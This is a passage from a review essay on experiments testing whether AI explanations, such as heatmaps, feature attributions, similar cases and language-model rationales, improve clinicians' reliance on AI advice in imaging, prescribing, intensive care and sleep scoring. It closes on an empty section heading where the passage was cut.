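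Poor heatmaps cannot be the whole explanation. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2023) compared 16 methods of making heatmaps and chose SmoothGrad because it reflected their model's computation most faithfully. They recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to read 25 brain scans each; 29 finished. The neurosurgeons had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of the brain tumour glioma, from grades II and III. For each scan, they gave their own answer, answered again after seeing the model's prediction, and gave a final answer after seeing the heatmap.

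| Stage | Average accuracy | Change from previous stage |
|---|---:|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% | |
| With prediction | 87.7% | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| With prediction and heatmap | 88.5% | Not significant (p = 0.35) |

The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans, so a neurosurgeon who copied every prediction would have scored 88.0%. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to participants coming to agree with the model, since they changed their answers only when they disagreed with it. The heatmaps did not describe clinical features or give reasons that could have helped the neurosurgeons identify the model's three errors.

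The participants also rated each heatmap from 0 to 10 for how well it agreed with their own clinical judgment. Jin and colleagues give four examples:

| Model's prediction | True grade | Average rating of heatmap |
|---|---|---:|
| Right | Glioblastoma | 7.3 |
| Right | II or III | 3.1 |
| Wrong | Glioblastoma | 4.1 |
| Wrong | II or III | 6.7 |

The researchers question the recorded grade of the last tumour. Even excluding that tumour, one correct prediction had a less convincing heatmap than an incorrect one. Neurosurgeons who followed only predictions with plausible heatmaps would have rejected some good advice.

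The order of the stages limits what this experiment can show. The neurosurgeons had already answered twice before they saw the heatmap, so it could help only by leading them to change an answer they had already given. Someone who saw the prediction and heatmap together might respond differently, for better or worse.

### Finding an abnormality that is easy to miss

Marks on an image are more useful when the main difficulty is finding the abnormality. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied two groups: radiologists, and internal or emergency medicine physicians, who read X-rays but do not specialise in them. All participants saw eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where the suggested condition was. The researchers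 labelled some advice as coming from an AI and some as coming from an experienced radiologist.

The marks improved the non-radiologists' average accuracy by 5.66% (p = 0.042). Radiologists did 3.41% better, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). They were already accurate without the marks and had little room to improve, though the marks seemed to help them much more on the hardest case. These results come from six cases and exclude two X-rays, one that was normal and had nothing to mark and one that lost its marks to a technical fault.

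The experiment shows that a mark can reduce under-reliance, particularly outside a physician's specialty. It didn't test whether marks improve discernment, because all the advice was correct and a physician who accepted everything without looking would have had a perfect score. Physicians might have found a misleading mark just as persuasive.

An online experiment in 2022 did include wrong advice. It recruited 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. They read eight chest X-rays with advice that the researchers said came from "ChestAId", an AI tool about as good as an expert. The advice was actually simulated. It was right for six X-rays and wrong for the other two, which were chosen at random for each physician.

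Half the design concerned marked regions. One group of physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease, with a note that the tool had found the two similar. These are the shares of diagnoses that were right:

| ChestAId's advice | With a marked region | With a typical case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
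| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

When the AI's advice was correct, physicians made clearly better diagnoses with marked regions. The benefit was largest for a rib fracture, which they identified 64% of the time with a box and 46% with a typical case. A fracture is easy to overlook, but a physician can confirm it quickly once a box shows where to look. This benefit fits the theory that explanations help when they make correct advice easier to check.

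Neither display protected physicians from wrong advice. For an X-ray showing a collapsed right lung, 153 of 158 diagnoses were right when ChestAId identified the collapse, compared with 15 of 57 when it suggested pneumonia. The small difference between the two displays under wrong advice was not significant, but the researchers warn that they may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a difference.

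If a tool is right three times out of four, as ChestAId was, these rates give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with marked regions and 70.5% with typical cases. The five-point advantage of marked regions comes entirely from cases where the advice was right. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either display was better than the recommendation alone.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", which they defined as how quickly each physician's diagnosis moved towards or away from the advice. Physicians moved towards the advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification, but when the advice was right, it could equally mean that the box made verification faster. The quicker movement towards wrong advice is more worrying, although it did not produce a significant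 difference in accuracy.

Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical cases to imitate a high-performing tool. Physicians may respond differently to the blurred and sometimes misplaced patches that real software produces.

*Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT* (2026) tested qER, commercial software that lists abnormalities on head CT scans and, as Novak (2026) shows, marks their location. Thirty British readers, including radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers, read 150 scans alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the software. With it, they identified 89.7% of critical abnormalities, up from 82.8%, but correctly cleared 78.9% of scans without such abnormalities, down from 84.5%.

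Signal detection theory can also be applied to these figures, but here it measures how well readers detect disease rather than how well they judge advice. Sensitivity rose only slightly, from about 1.96 to 2.07, while the threshold moved from about 0.03 to −0.23. The main change was therefore that readers became more willing to call a scan abnormal, which may be worthwhile when a missed bleed could kill someone. Every reader with the software saw both its findings and its marks, so it is impossible to tell which caused the change.

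### Comparing a patient with earlier cases

Similar cases show the clinician an example of what the model treats as typical, which a coloured patch doesn't, but the clinician still has to decide whether the resemblance matters. In the ChestAId experiment, physicians spent longer on advice with a typical case than on advice with a marked region. When the advice was right, they took about 23 seconds with a typical case, compared with 19 with a marked region, and were less accurate.

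Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a display that combined heatmaps with similar cases. Their model estimated the age of a fetus by comparing parts of its ultrasound image with parts of images from the training data, and the display showed those training images with heatmaps. In effect, it explained an estimate of about 30 weeks by the fetus's resemblance to others of that age.

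Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of the fetus in 65 images at each of three stages:

| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's prediction greatly reduced participants' average error (p = 0.008), but the further reduction with explanations was not significant (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its predictions.

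For a numerical estimate, researchers can measure reliance by how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 150 days, the model estimates 170 and the sonographer settles on 163, the weight is 13 ÷ 20, or 0.65. The average weight in the experiment was also 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant change.

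The ten participants varied widely around these averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every prediction at both stages. Some participants' estimates became less accurate with explanations. Those who said the explanations helped them generally did improve (a correlation of −0.74 between reported helpfulness and change in error), but nothing the researchers asked beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a useful predictor.

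The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally work out fetal age from measurements, not by eye. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this could have made participants more willing to defer to the model. They also suspect that some participants lost trust in the model because its comparisons did not match how they made their own estimates.

### The cost of ignoring right advice

The biased models in the respiratory failure experiment show how much harm wrong advice can do, but when a tool is usually right, clinicians may make more mistakes by ignoring it than by following it. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. In their experiment, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries each looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every scan three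 times in separate sessions: once without AI, once with a bare prediction and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. The order was random, which avoids the practice effects that complicate the glioma and fetal-age experiments.

*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. According to Yesil's (2026) summary, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, the trial included 50 radiologists and 75 novices, and the AI was correct 80% of the time. Under-reliance reduced diagnostic performance more than over-reliance did, and participants who rejected correct advice tended to be unsure of their diagnosis.

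This does not mean that clinicians were more likely to reject a right recommendation than to accept a wrong one. With an 80% accurate tool and 50 scans, each participant sees 40 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. Suppose someone rejects 15% of the right ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. They make six errors through under-reliance and four through over-reliance, even though they are much more likely to err when a recommendation is wrong. These rates are invented, but they show why the balance between the two kinds of error depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool were right only half the time, the same person would make about four errors through under-reliance and ten through over-reliance.

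Marked scans reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly when a bleed was hard to see. Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with accurate, marked advice (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. But the comparison is with no AI, so the figure includes the benefit of the prediction itself, and it excludes cases where the advice was wrong. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues do not report a corresponding fall in over-reliance, and they conclude that improving reliance will take more than current explanation methods.

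Other experiments also found under-reliance to be the bigger problem. In the fetal-age experiment, participants who saw explanations failed to rely on a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they relied on a worse one. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and other tests, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI's advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than accepting bad advice. These results suggest that the brain-scan finding is not limited to head CT, although they do not come from tests of heatmaps.

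### Effects on confidence and trust

Explanations raised decision confidence in some of these experiments and made no clear difference in others. The clearest increase was among dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a system that distinguishes melanoma from ordinary moles and explains its diagnoses much as a dermatologist would. In a three-phase experiment, dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses with this system than with conventional AI, and they trusted it more. The researchers also assessed accuracy, but the benefits they highlight are in confidence and trust.

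In the fetal-age experiment, explanations increased confidence by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. This change was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the improvement in error, which looked larger, was not. One likely reason is that the researchers tested confidence across hundreds of individual estimates but tested error across ten people's averages. They also compared errors between stages using a test designed for separate groups, although the same people took part in each stage. The experiment was therefore much better at detecting small changes in confidence than changes in accuracy.

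Participants became slightly surer of their decisions, but they did not come to trust the algorithm more. After they saw explanations, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.30 to 3.00 and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.50 to 3.10, though neither change was significant. But by the end of the experiment, participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such a tool in their own practice than they had been at the start (3.50 against 4.30, p = 0.046). A single measure of "confidence" would have missed either this drop or the increase in their confidence in their decisions.

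Marks on X-rays improved the accuracy of physicians reading outside their specialty but made almost no difference to their confidence. Radiologists in the same experiment rated their confidence 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale when the researchers attributed the advice to AI rather than to a human radiologist. In the ChestAId experiment, physicians were more confident after right advice than after wrong advice, but the type of explanation did not significantly affect their confidence. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were more accurate but no more confident in their diagnoses.

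The reporting radiographers' trust depended on whether the display matched their own reading. The absolute correlation between trust and agreement was 0.52 to 0.58 for heatmaps and 0.31 to 0.37 for the verdict. Rainey and colleagues therefore recommend that developers make heatmaps more precise. This could remove a source of needless distrust, but a well-placed patch might also increase trust in a wrong diagnosis, as it could for the man with heart failure.

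### Locations and reasons

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare it with the same prediction shown alone. Three of the experiments with reported figures allow this comparison, and a fourth compares the same written advice with and without marks:

| Experiment | Added benefit of the explanation | Wrong advice included? |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, reasonably accurate model | 1.5 percentage points | Yes |
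| Respiratory failure, biased models | No recovery from the loss | Yes |
| Glioma | 0.8 percentage points, not significant | Yes, 3 of 25 cases |
| Fetal age | 1.4 days less error, not significant | Yes, errors of varying size |
| Chest X-rays, non-radiologists | 5.66%, significant | No |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 3.41%, not significant | No |

Adding an explanation clearly improved on the advice alone in only one experiment, which included no wrong advice and tested physicians working outside their specialty. The other estimated effects are small, though the glioma and fetal-age studies had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an August 2026 skin-disease experiment in which clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

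The wider medical literature is similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that includes other kinds of explanation, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Of ten studies of attitudes such as trust, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. Some of the decreases were useful because the explanation accompanied wrong advice.

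Part of the disagreement may come from treating every mark on an image as the same kind of explanation. A box around a rib fracture shows the physician where to check for a broken bone. A patch over a brain tumour doesn't explain why the model graded it IV, because the neurosurgeon can already see the tumour and needs to know which of its features led to the grade. With the biased models, the marked location was the evidence of a fault, but clinicians still had to work out what the model had found there.

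*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found the same division within a single task. Staging a cancer means finding the tumour and any spread, then applying rules that turn those findings into a stage. Marks on the scan helped readers check individual lesions but not how the AI had combined them into a stage. Readers most trusted an explanation that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to use.

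## Experiments with risk factors, signals and treatment suggestions

When an AI tool draws a box around a rib on an image, the physician can look there for the fracture. Many clinical tools estimate a risk, suggest a dose or name a drug, and the clinician may not find out for weeks, if ever, whether the advice was good. Experiments with these tools are also harder to score. Some researchers ask experts to define the right answer, while others measure only how much the advice changes participants' decisions.

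### Choosing an antidepressant

Doctors often choose antidepressants by trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying up to four. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, 17 online vignettes of patients with depression. Five vignettes came without advice, and the other 12 came with simulated AI recommendations, two-thirds of them correct. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model so that participants would not form a general view of the AI's accuracy.

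Five specialists rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. A participant's score was the most common rating of the drug they picked.

Some recommendations came alone and others with one of three additions. The first was a placebo, a sentence saying only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. The second was a form of feature attribution that highlighted four contributing aspects of the patient's history. The third was a set of prescribing rules from two experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. These were the average scores:

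| Display | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendation alone | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With contributing features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 with no recommendation, but significantly lower (0.262, p = 0.004) with a wrong recommendation that came with contributing features. The type of explanation made no significant difference when the recommendation was right.

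The experiment is good evidence that the features failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but weak evidence that they did extra harm. The score was 0.357 in cases with no bad advice, 0.298 with a wrong recommendation alone, and 0.262 with a wrong recommendation and features. The two scores under wrong advice differ by only 0.036, out of a total fall of 0.095. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, and Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference under wrong advice apart from the total fall.

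Clinicians also often failed to follow good advice. Choosing the recommended drug every time it was right would have scored 1 on those cases, but clinicians averaged 0.384, so they chose it at most 38% of the time. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667 across all 12 cases. Clinicians scored 0.356 with the recommendations, almost the same as without them, because right advice helped a little in each case and wrong advice, which was less common, hurt more in each case.

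The clinicians' confidence in their decisions was not a useful indicator of errors, because it barely changed when the advice was wrong. It averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Their ratings of the AI's usefulness were also a poor indicator of whether they followed its recommendations. Clinicians with greater familiarity with machine learning tended to rate the AI as more useful, but those who said they were extremely familiar chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar.

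### A true list behind the wrong drug

One patient in the vignettes had hypertensive heart disease, which is heart damage from long-standing high blood pressure. The wrong recommendation for this patient was venlafaxine, an antidepressant that can raise blood pressure.

The model and figures in this example are invented. A 38-year-old woman with this condition has already tried one antidepressant without success. The model predicts her chance of staying on each drug for at least three months, a score that participants in the experiment also saw. It recommends venlafaxine because her predicted chance is highest for that drug, at 74%. The average for venlafaxine across patients is 60%, and feature attribution divides the 14-point difference as follows:

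| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---:|
| An earlier antidepressant failed | +6 points |
| Symptoms for ten months | +4 points |
| Hypertensive heart disease | +3 points |
| Age 38 | +1 point |

Venlafaxine is a poor choice for this patient, even though every entry in the list is true of her, the sum is correct, and the list accurately reflects the model's calculation. The list shows why the model predicts that she will keep taking the drug. It can't show how the drug would affect her blood pressure, because the model never estimated that.

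The entry for heart disease could even be reassuring. A psychiatrist who glances at the list may assume that the tool has allowed for the patient's heart condition and rated the drug safe, when the condition counted in the drug's favour, perhaps because people with heart disease see doctors more often and so renew more prescriptions. If heart disease had not affected the prediction, it would not have appeared on the list, and the psychiatrist would have had to notice its absence.

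To catch the mistake, the psychiatrist has to know that venlafaxine can raise blood pressure and remember this at the right moment. A rule such as "avoid venlafaxine in patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure" would help because it connects a fact about the patient to an effect of the drug. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who saw prescribing rules scored highest on average when the advice was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance.

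*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, likewise states that post hoc explanations approximate the model and do not describe causes. It also says they can expose implausible model behaviour. If the woman's list had included her hospital record number, the psychiatrist would have had good reason to distrust the recommendation, but a list of ordinary clinical facts gives no such warning.

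### Misreading a correct explanation

Clinicians can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct number. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees a SHAP value for age in a prediction of heart disease. The doctor may assume that similar patients of about the same age would have similar values, or that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. Either assumption can be false, because age's contribution may depend on the patient's other characteristics. Even if SHAP values rise steadily with age across many patients, one patient's predicted risk may not rise if only their age increased. In additive models, where each factor contributes separately, SHAP values match such changes exactly.

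Users can also make the simpler mistake of reading the wrong list. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a dashboard with a chat assistant, both of which explained the same heart disease model using the same methods, including SHAP. Five people with healthcare backgrounds, mostly students, used both and were asked to find the factor that contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. The dashboard showed rankings for the patient and for the whole model side by side, and all five gave the top factor for the whole model. With the assistant, which answered about the patient in question, four of the five gave the right kind of answer, though for a different patient.

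One participant thought that Gemini, the language model running the conversation, also made the predictions. That mistake would make it hard to judge how reliable the predictions were. Participants typically rated the assistant two points higher out of five for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but no higher for trust.

Barbu and colleagues had only five participants left after excluding five of their ten recruits over signs of AI-written answers or other cheating. They did not test whether either interface helped people reject wrong predictions. All three interviewed participants wanted a combination of the two interfaces.

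### Doses in intensive care

Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, disagree about how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Because there is no agreed correct dose, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how far advice shifted doctors' prescriptions. The advice came from AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

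Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed both treatments for 16 patients, the first four for practice. Depending on the case, they saw the patient's data alone or with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions. The table gives the average difference, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed with the patient's data alone.

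| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the differences with AI advice were statistically significant, and adding the explanation did not increase the advice's influence. Doctors also didn't take significantly longer with the explanation (83 seconds per case) than with the AI's doses alone (79 seconds). They may have ignored the explanation, or they may have read its five-item list in a few seconds. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors may already have adjusted their doses as far as they were willing to after seeing the AI's doses alone.

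The explanation may also have been unpersuasive. AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and bases each patient's doses on their group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Like the psychiatrist's list, it explained the wrong thing, because it showed why the patient belonged in the group but not why that group should receive those doses. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

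Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that chose a display by asking staff which was most useful would therefore learn little about which one changed their prescriptions.

The experiment had no wrong doses, so it can't measure discernment. Some doses are clearly unsafe, though. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* gives the example of dramatically increasing the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is already high and who has sepsis from infected, leaking heart valves. A doctor could recognise that error from the patient's condition without any explanation.

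On a ward, doctors can also adjust the dose after seeing how a patient responds, but wrong advice may affect how they interpret that response. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective in those patients.

### When explanations added influence

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, got a different result with 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Participants read a patient's past diagnoses, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw an AI's prediction and estimated again. They did this for two patients, and the AI correctly predicted a heart attack for both. For one patient, it also highlighted the past diagnoses behind its prediction and showed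 diagnoses absent from the patient's history that would have changed it.

The researchers counted the AI's prediction as an estimate of 100%. The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.002). At those weights, a participant whose first estimate was 40% would keep it after seeing the prediction alone, but would raise it to about 59% after seeing the prediction with the explanation. Participants' confidence and stated trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two displays, and most participants were dissatisfied with the explanation.

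Both predictions were right, so the extra influence was helpful. Panigutti and colleagues didn't test whether participants would have moved as readily towards a wrong prediction. A weight of 1 would not have been ideal, because it would have meant complete certainty that the patient was about to have a heart attack.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes the clinical evidence as showing that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily improving discernment. The heart attack experiment fits that summary, but the intensive-care experiment doesn't, because its explanations did not change that weight. The results may differ because the AI's suggested doses alone already had a substantial effect on intensive-care doctors, which left less for an explanation to add, whereas the heart attack prediction alone had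 no effect on the typical participant.

The form of an explanation can also affect how much it influences people. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a clinical explanation increased clinicians' acceptance of advice more than a SHAP chart did. According to Barbu and colleagues, the participants were 63 surgeons and physicians prescribing blood products before operations. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another feature attribution method among medical students and the general public. Participants reported more trust in the other method, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for format, which suggests that people preferred text to charts.

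If clinicians follow advice more readily because the same factors appear in a sentence instead of a chart, they will probably also follow it more readily for the woman with heart disease. The sentence would make the case for venlafaxine easier for her psychiatrist to read, but it still wouldn't mention her blood pressure.

### Suggestions in sleep recordings

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested explanations on an everyday professional task. Eight sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. An AI suggested where arousals began, in some sessions with no further information and in others with confidence scores and charts of the signals behind each suggestion. Scorers either had the AI from the start or used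 it to check marks they had already made.

Kraft and colleagues report that this added information improved relative performance by about 18% overall and 30% when scorers were checking their own marks. These are not gains in accuracy. The researchers took each scorer's F1 score, which combines the share of marks that were right with the share of arousals found, and divided it by the AI's own F1 score on the same recording. Each condition used a different recording, and the AI did worse on the recordings that came with explanations:

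| Condition | Scorer with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking, suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Checking, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| From the start, suggestions only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

About half of the 30% improvement comes from the AI's lower score on the explained recording. When scorers had the AI from the start, their own average score was lower with explanations, even though the ratio was higher. The display and the recording always changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of any difference was due to the explanations.

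The AI's measured benefit depended on which marks counted as correct. Checking with the AI raised scorers' average F1 from 0.42 to 0.56 when the researchers used the hospital marks on which they had trained it. The average was 0.57 with or without the AI when they used a consensus of the hospital's marks and the scorers' own unaided marks. By the consensus standard, the average scorer gained about 13 correct marks and 34 false ones with the AI. Kraft and colleagues conclude that scorers could not reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

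These figures combine sessions with and without explanations. The consensus is also an imperfect standard because it includes the unaided work it is used to judge, and because the scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

The charts suggested that the AI relied most on breathing and pulse, a possible warning sign because clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. One scorer remarked that the AI used very different data from what an evaluator normally looks at. Scorers still rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility on average.

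The eight scorers also trusted the AI more with explanations (8.8 out of 10, against 7.3 without), and all said the explanations helped them check its suggestions. Sessions with explanations took about twice as long, partly because the researchers required scorers to engage with the explanations. One scorer said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On the recordings that scorers checked, 62% of the AI's marks were right by the hospital's standard and 35% by the consensus. That scorer added most of the AI's suggestions and finished with more false marks than anyone else.

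## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model can write out a full argument and draw on medical knowledge that the prediction was not based on. For the woman with hypertensive heart disease, a written explanation could warn about her blood pressure, but it could also argue fluently for venlafaxine.

Researchers in three recent experiments seem to disagree about whether explanations written by language models help or mislead the people who read them. One group concluded that written explanations help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong. A second group concluded that step-by-step explanations help radiologists correct a model's errors, and a third concluded that explanations mislead lay people but not physicians. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how they scored the answers.

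### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 medical students in their clinical years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of 817 exam questions and chose among five drugs, one of which was right. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that answered 73.4% of the bank correctly. The students averaged 61.7% correct on ten similar questions without help.

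One case described a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw two drugs with probabilities, in this case 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. Half of each group also saw a paragraph comparing the man's test results with their targets and giving reasons to use a statin first.

The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs once before they saw the advice and once after. The researchers paid them by a rule that rewards honest estimates. Accuracy in this experiment is the share of points on the right drug, so a student who gave it 60 points scored 60%.

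| GPT-4o's advice | No explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Right advice was more common, so explanations helped on balance:

(0.73 × 6.3) − (0.27 × 4.9) = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

None of that gain came from catching errors. If both effects stayed the same with a less accurate tool, explanations would lower overall accuracy once the tool was right less than about 44% of the time.

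Explanations mattered most when the student and the AI disagreed. They raised final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, but lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3% when the first choice was right and the AI was wrong. The two effects were almost the same size, but the first situation was more common. By calculation from the published averages, it arose in about 29 of every 100 cases, and the second in only about 8.

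Every student had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which should have weakened anchoring. The explanations still moved students towards wrong drugs, so the result fits the fluency account better than the anchoring account.

### How far advice should move a belief

Khanna and colleagues describe this pattern with a model based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a student gives drug B a 30% chance of being right, and the AI then recommends it. They assume that the AI is right 73% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs. The AI would then recommend B with probability 0.73 if B is right, and 0.27 ÷ 4 = 0.0675 if another drug is right. The recommendation is therefore 10.8 times as likely when B is right as when it is wrong.

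The student should multiply the odds on B by that number. Odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, become about 4.6, which is a probability of 82%. An explanation adds another multiplier:

odds after advice = odds before × 10.8 × exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. If exp(λq) is 2, the student ends at 90% instead of 82%.

The model also assumes that q is the same on average for right and wrong advice. GPT-4o writes its reasons from the case without access to the correct answer, so its explanations may read as well for wrong recommendations as for right ones. If so, the extra multiplier pushes students equally hard towards right and wrong drugs. The assumption is plausible, but the experiment tests only its consequences. Blind ratings of the explanations would test it directly.

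Run backwards, the formula gives the accuracy a student seems to credit the AI with. Someone who moves from 30% to 90% is behaving as if the AI were right 84% of the time. (The researchers' own example, a move from 30% to 85%, implies 77% by their formula, although they give 85%.) These were the averages:

| GPT-4o's advice | Implied accuracy, no explanation | Implied accuracy, with explanation |
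|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise that, when the AI's advice was right, students treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. But they already overestimated its accuracy by 10.9 points when it gave no explanation.

Moving further than the formula allows isn't always a mistake. The formula treats the recommendation as the only new information, but a paragraph of reasons may remind a student of something they once learned about the drug. A student who then moves to 95% may be better informed. The losses on wrong advice show that better information can't explain all of these larger moves.

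### Discernment and confidence

The researchers conclude that explanations impaired discernment. They base this on the distance between each student's first and final division of points, measured on a scale from 0 to about 1.4. Explanations increased this distance by 0.030 when the advice was right and by 0.084 when it was wrong.

That distance depends on where the student starts, and students had usually already put more points on the AI's drug when it was correct, which left them less room to move. The estimates are also imprecise. After adjustment for students' characteristics, the increases were 0.068 and 0.115, with standard errors of 0.033 and 0.045, and the researchers report no test of whether the two increases differ.

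Discernment hardly changed when measured by implied accuracy, which takes the starting point into account. The gap between right and wrong advice was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them. The safer reading is that explanations made students more willing to follow any advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

The evidence on decision confidence is clearer. The researchers measured confidence by squaring each drug's share of a student's points and adding the squares, which gives 1 if all the points are on one drug and 0.2 if they are spread evenly. Explanations raised this score from 0.890 to 0.922 when the advice was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. For a student dividing the points between two drugs, the second change is equivalent to moving from a 91–9 split to a 94–6 split. Students who read an explanation for wrong advice were about as confident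 as students who received right advice without one, though they had put only 9.4% of their points on the right drug.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also divided students by the accuracy and confidence of their first answers. Inaccurate but confident students gained most from explanations, improving by 9.9 points overall. Accurate but unsure students lost 0.7 points overall, because with explanations they lost 12.4 points when the advice was wrong. This second group is more worrying because its members had good reason to doubt the AI and gave up much of that doubt. But the tendency for explanations to harm accurate students more when the advice was wrong was not statistically significant in the regression.

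### Explanations beside probabilities

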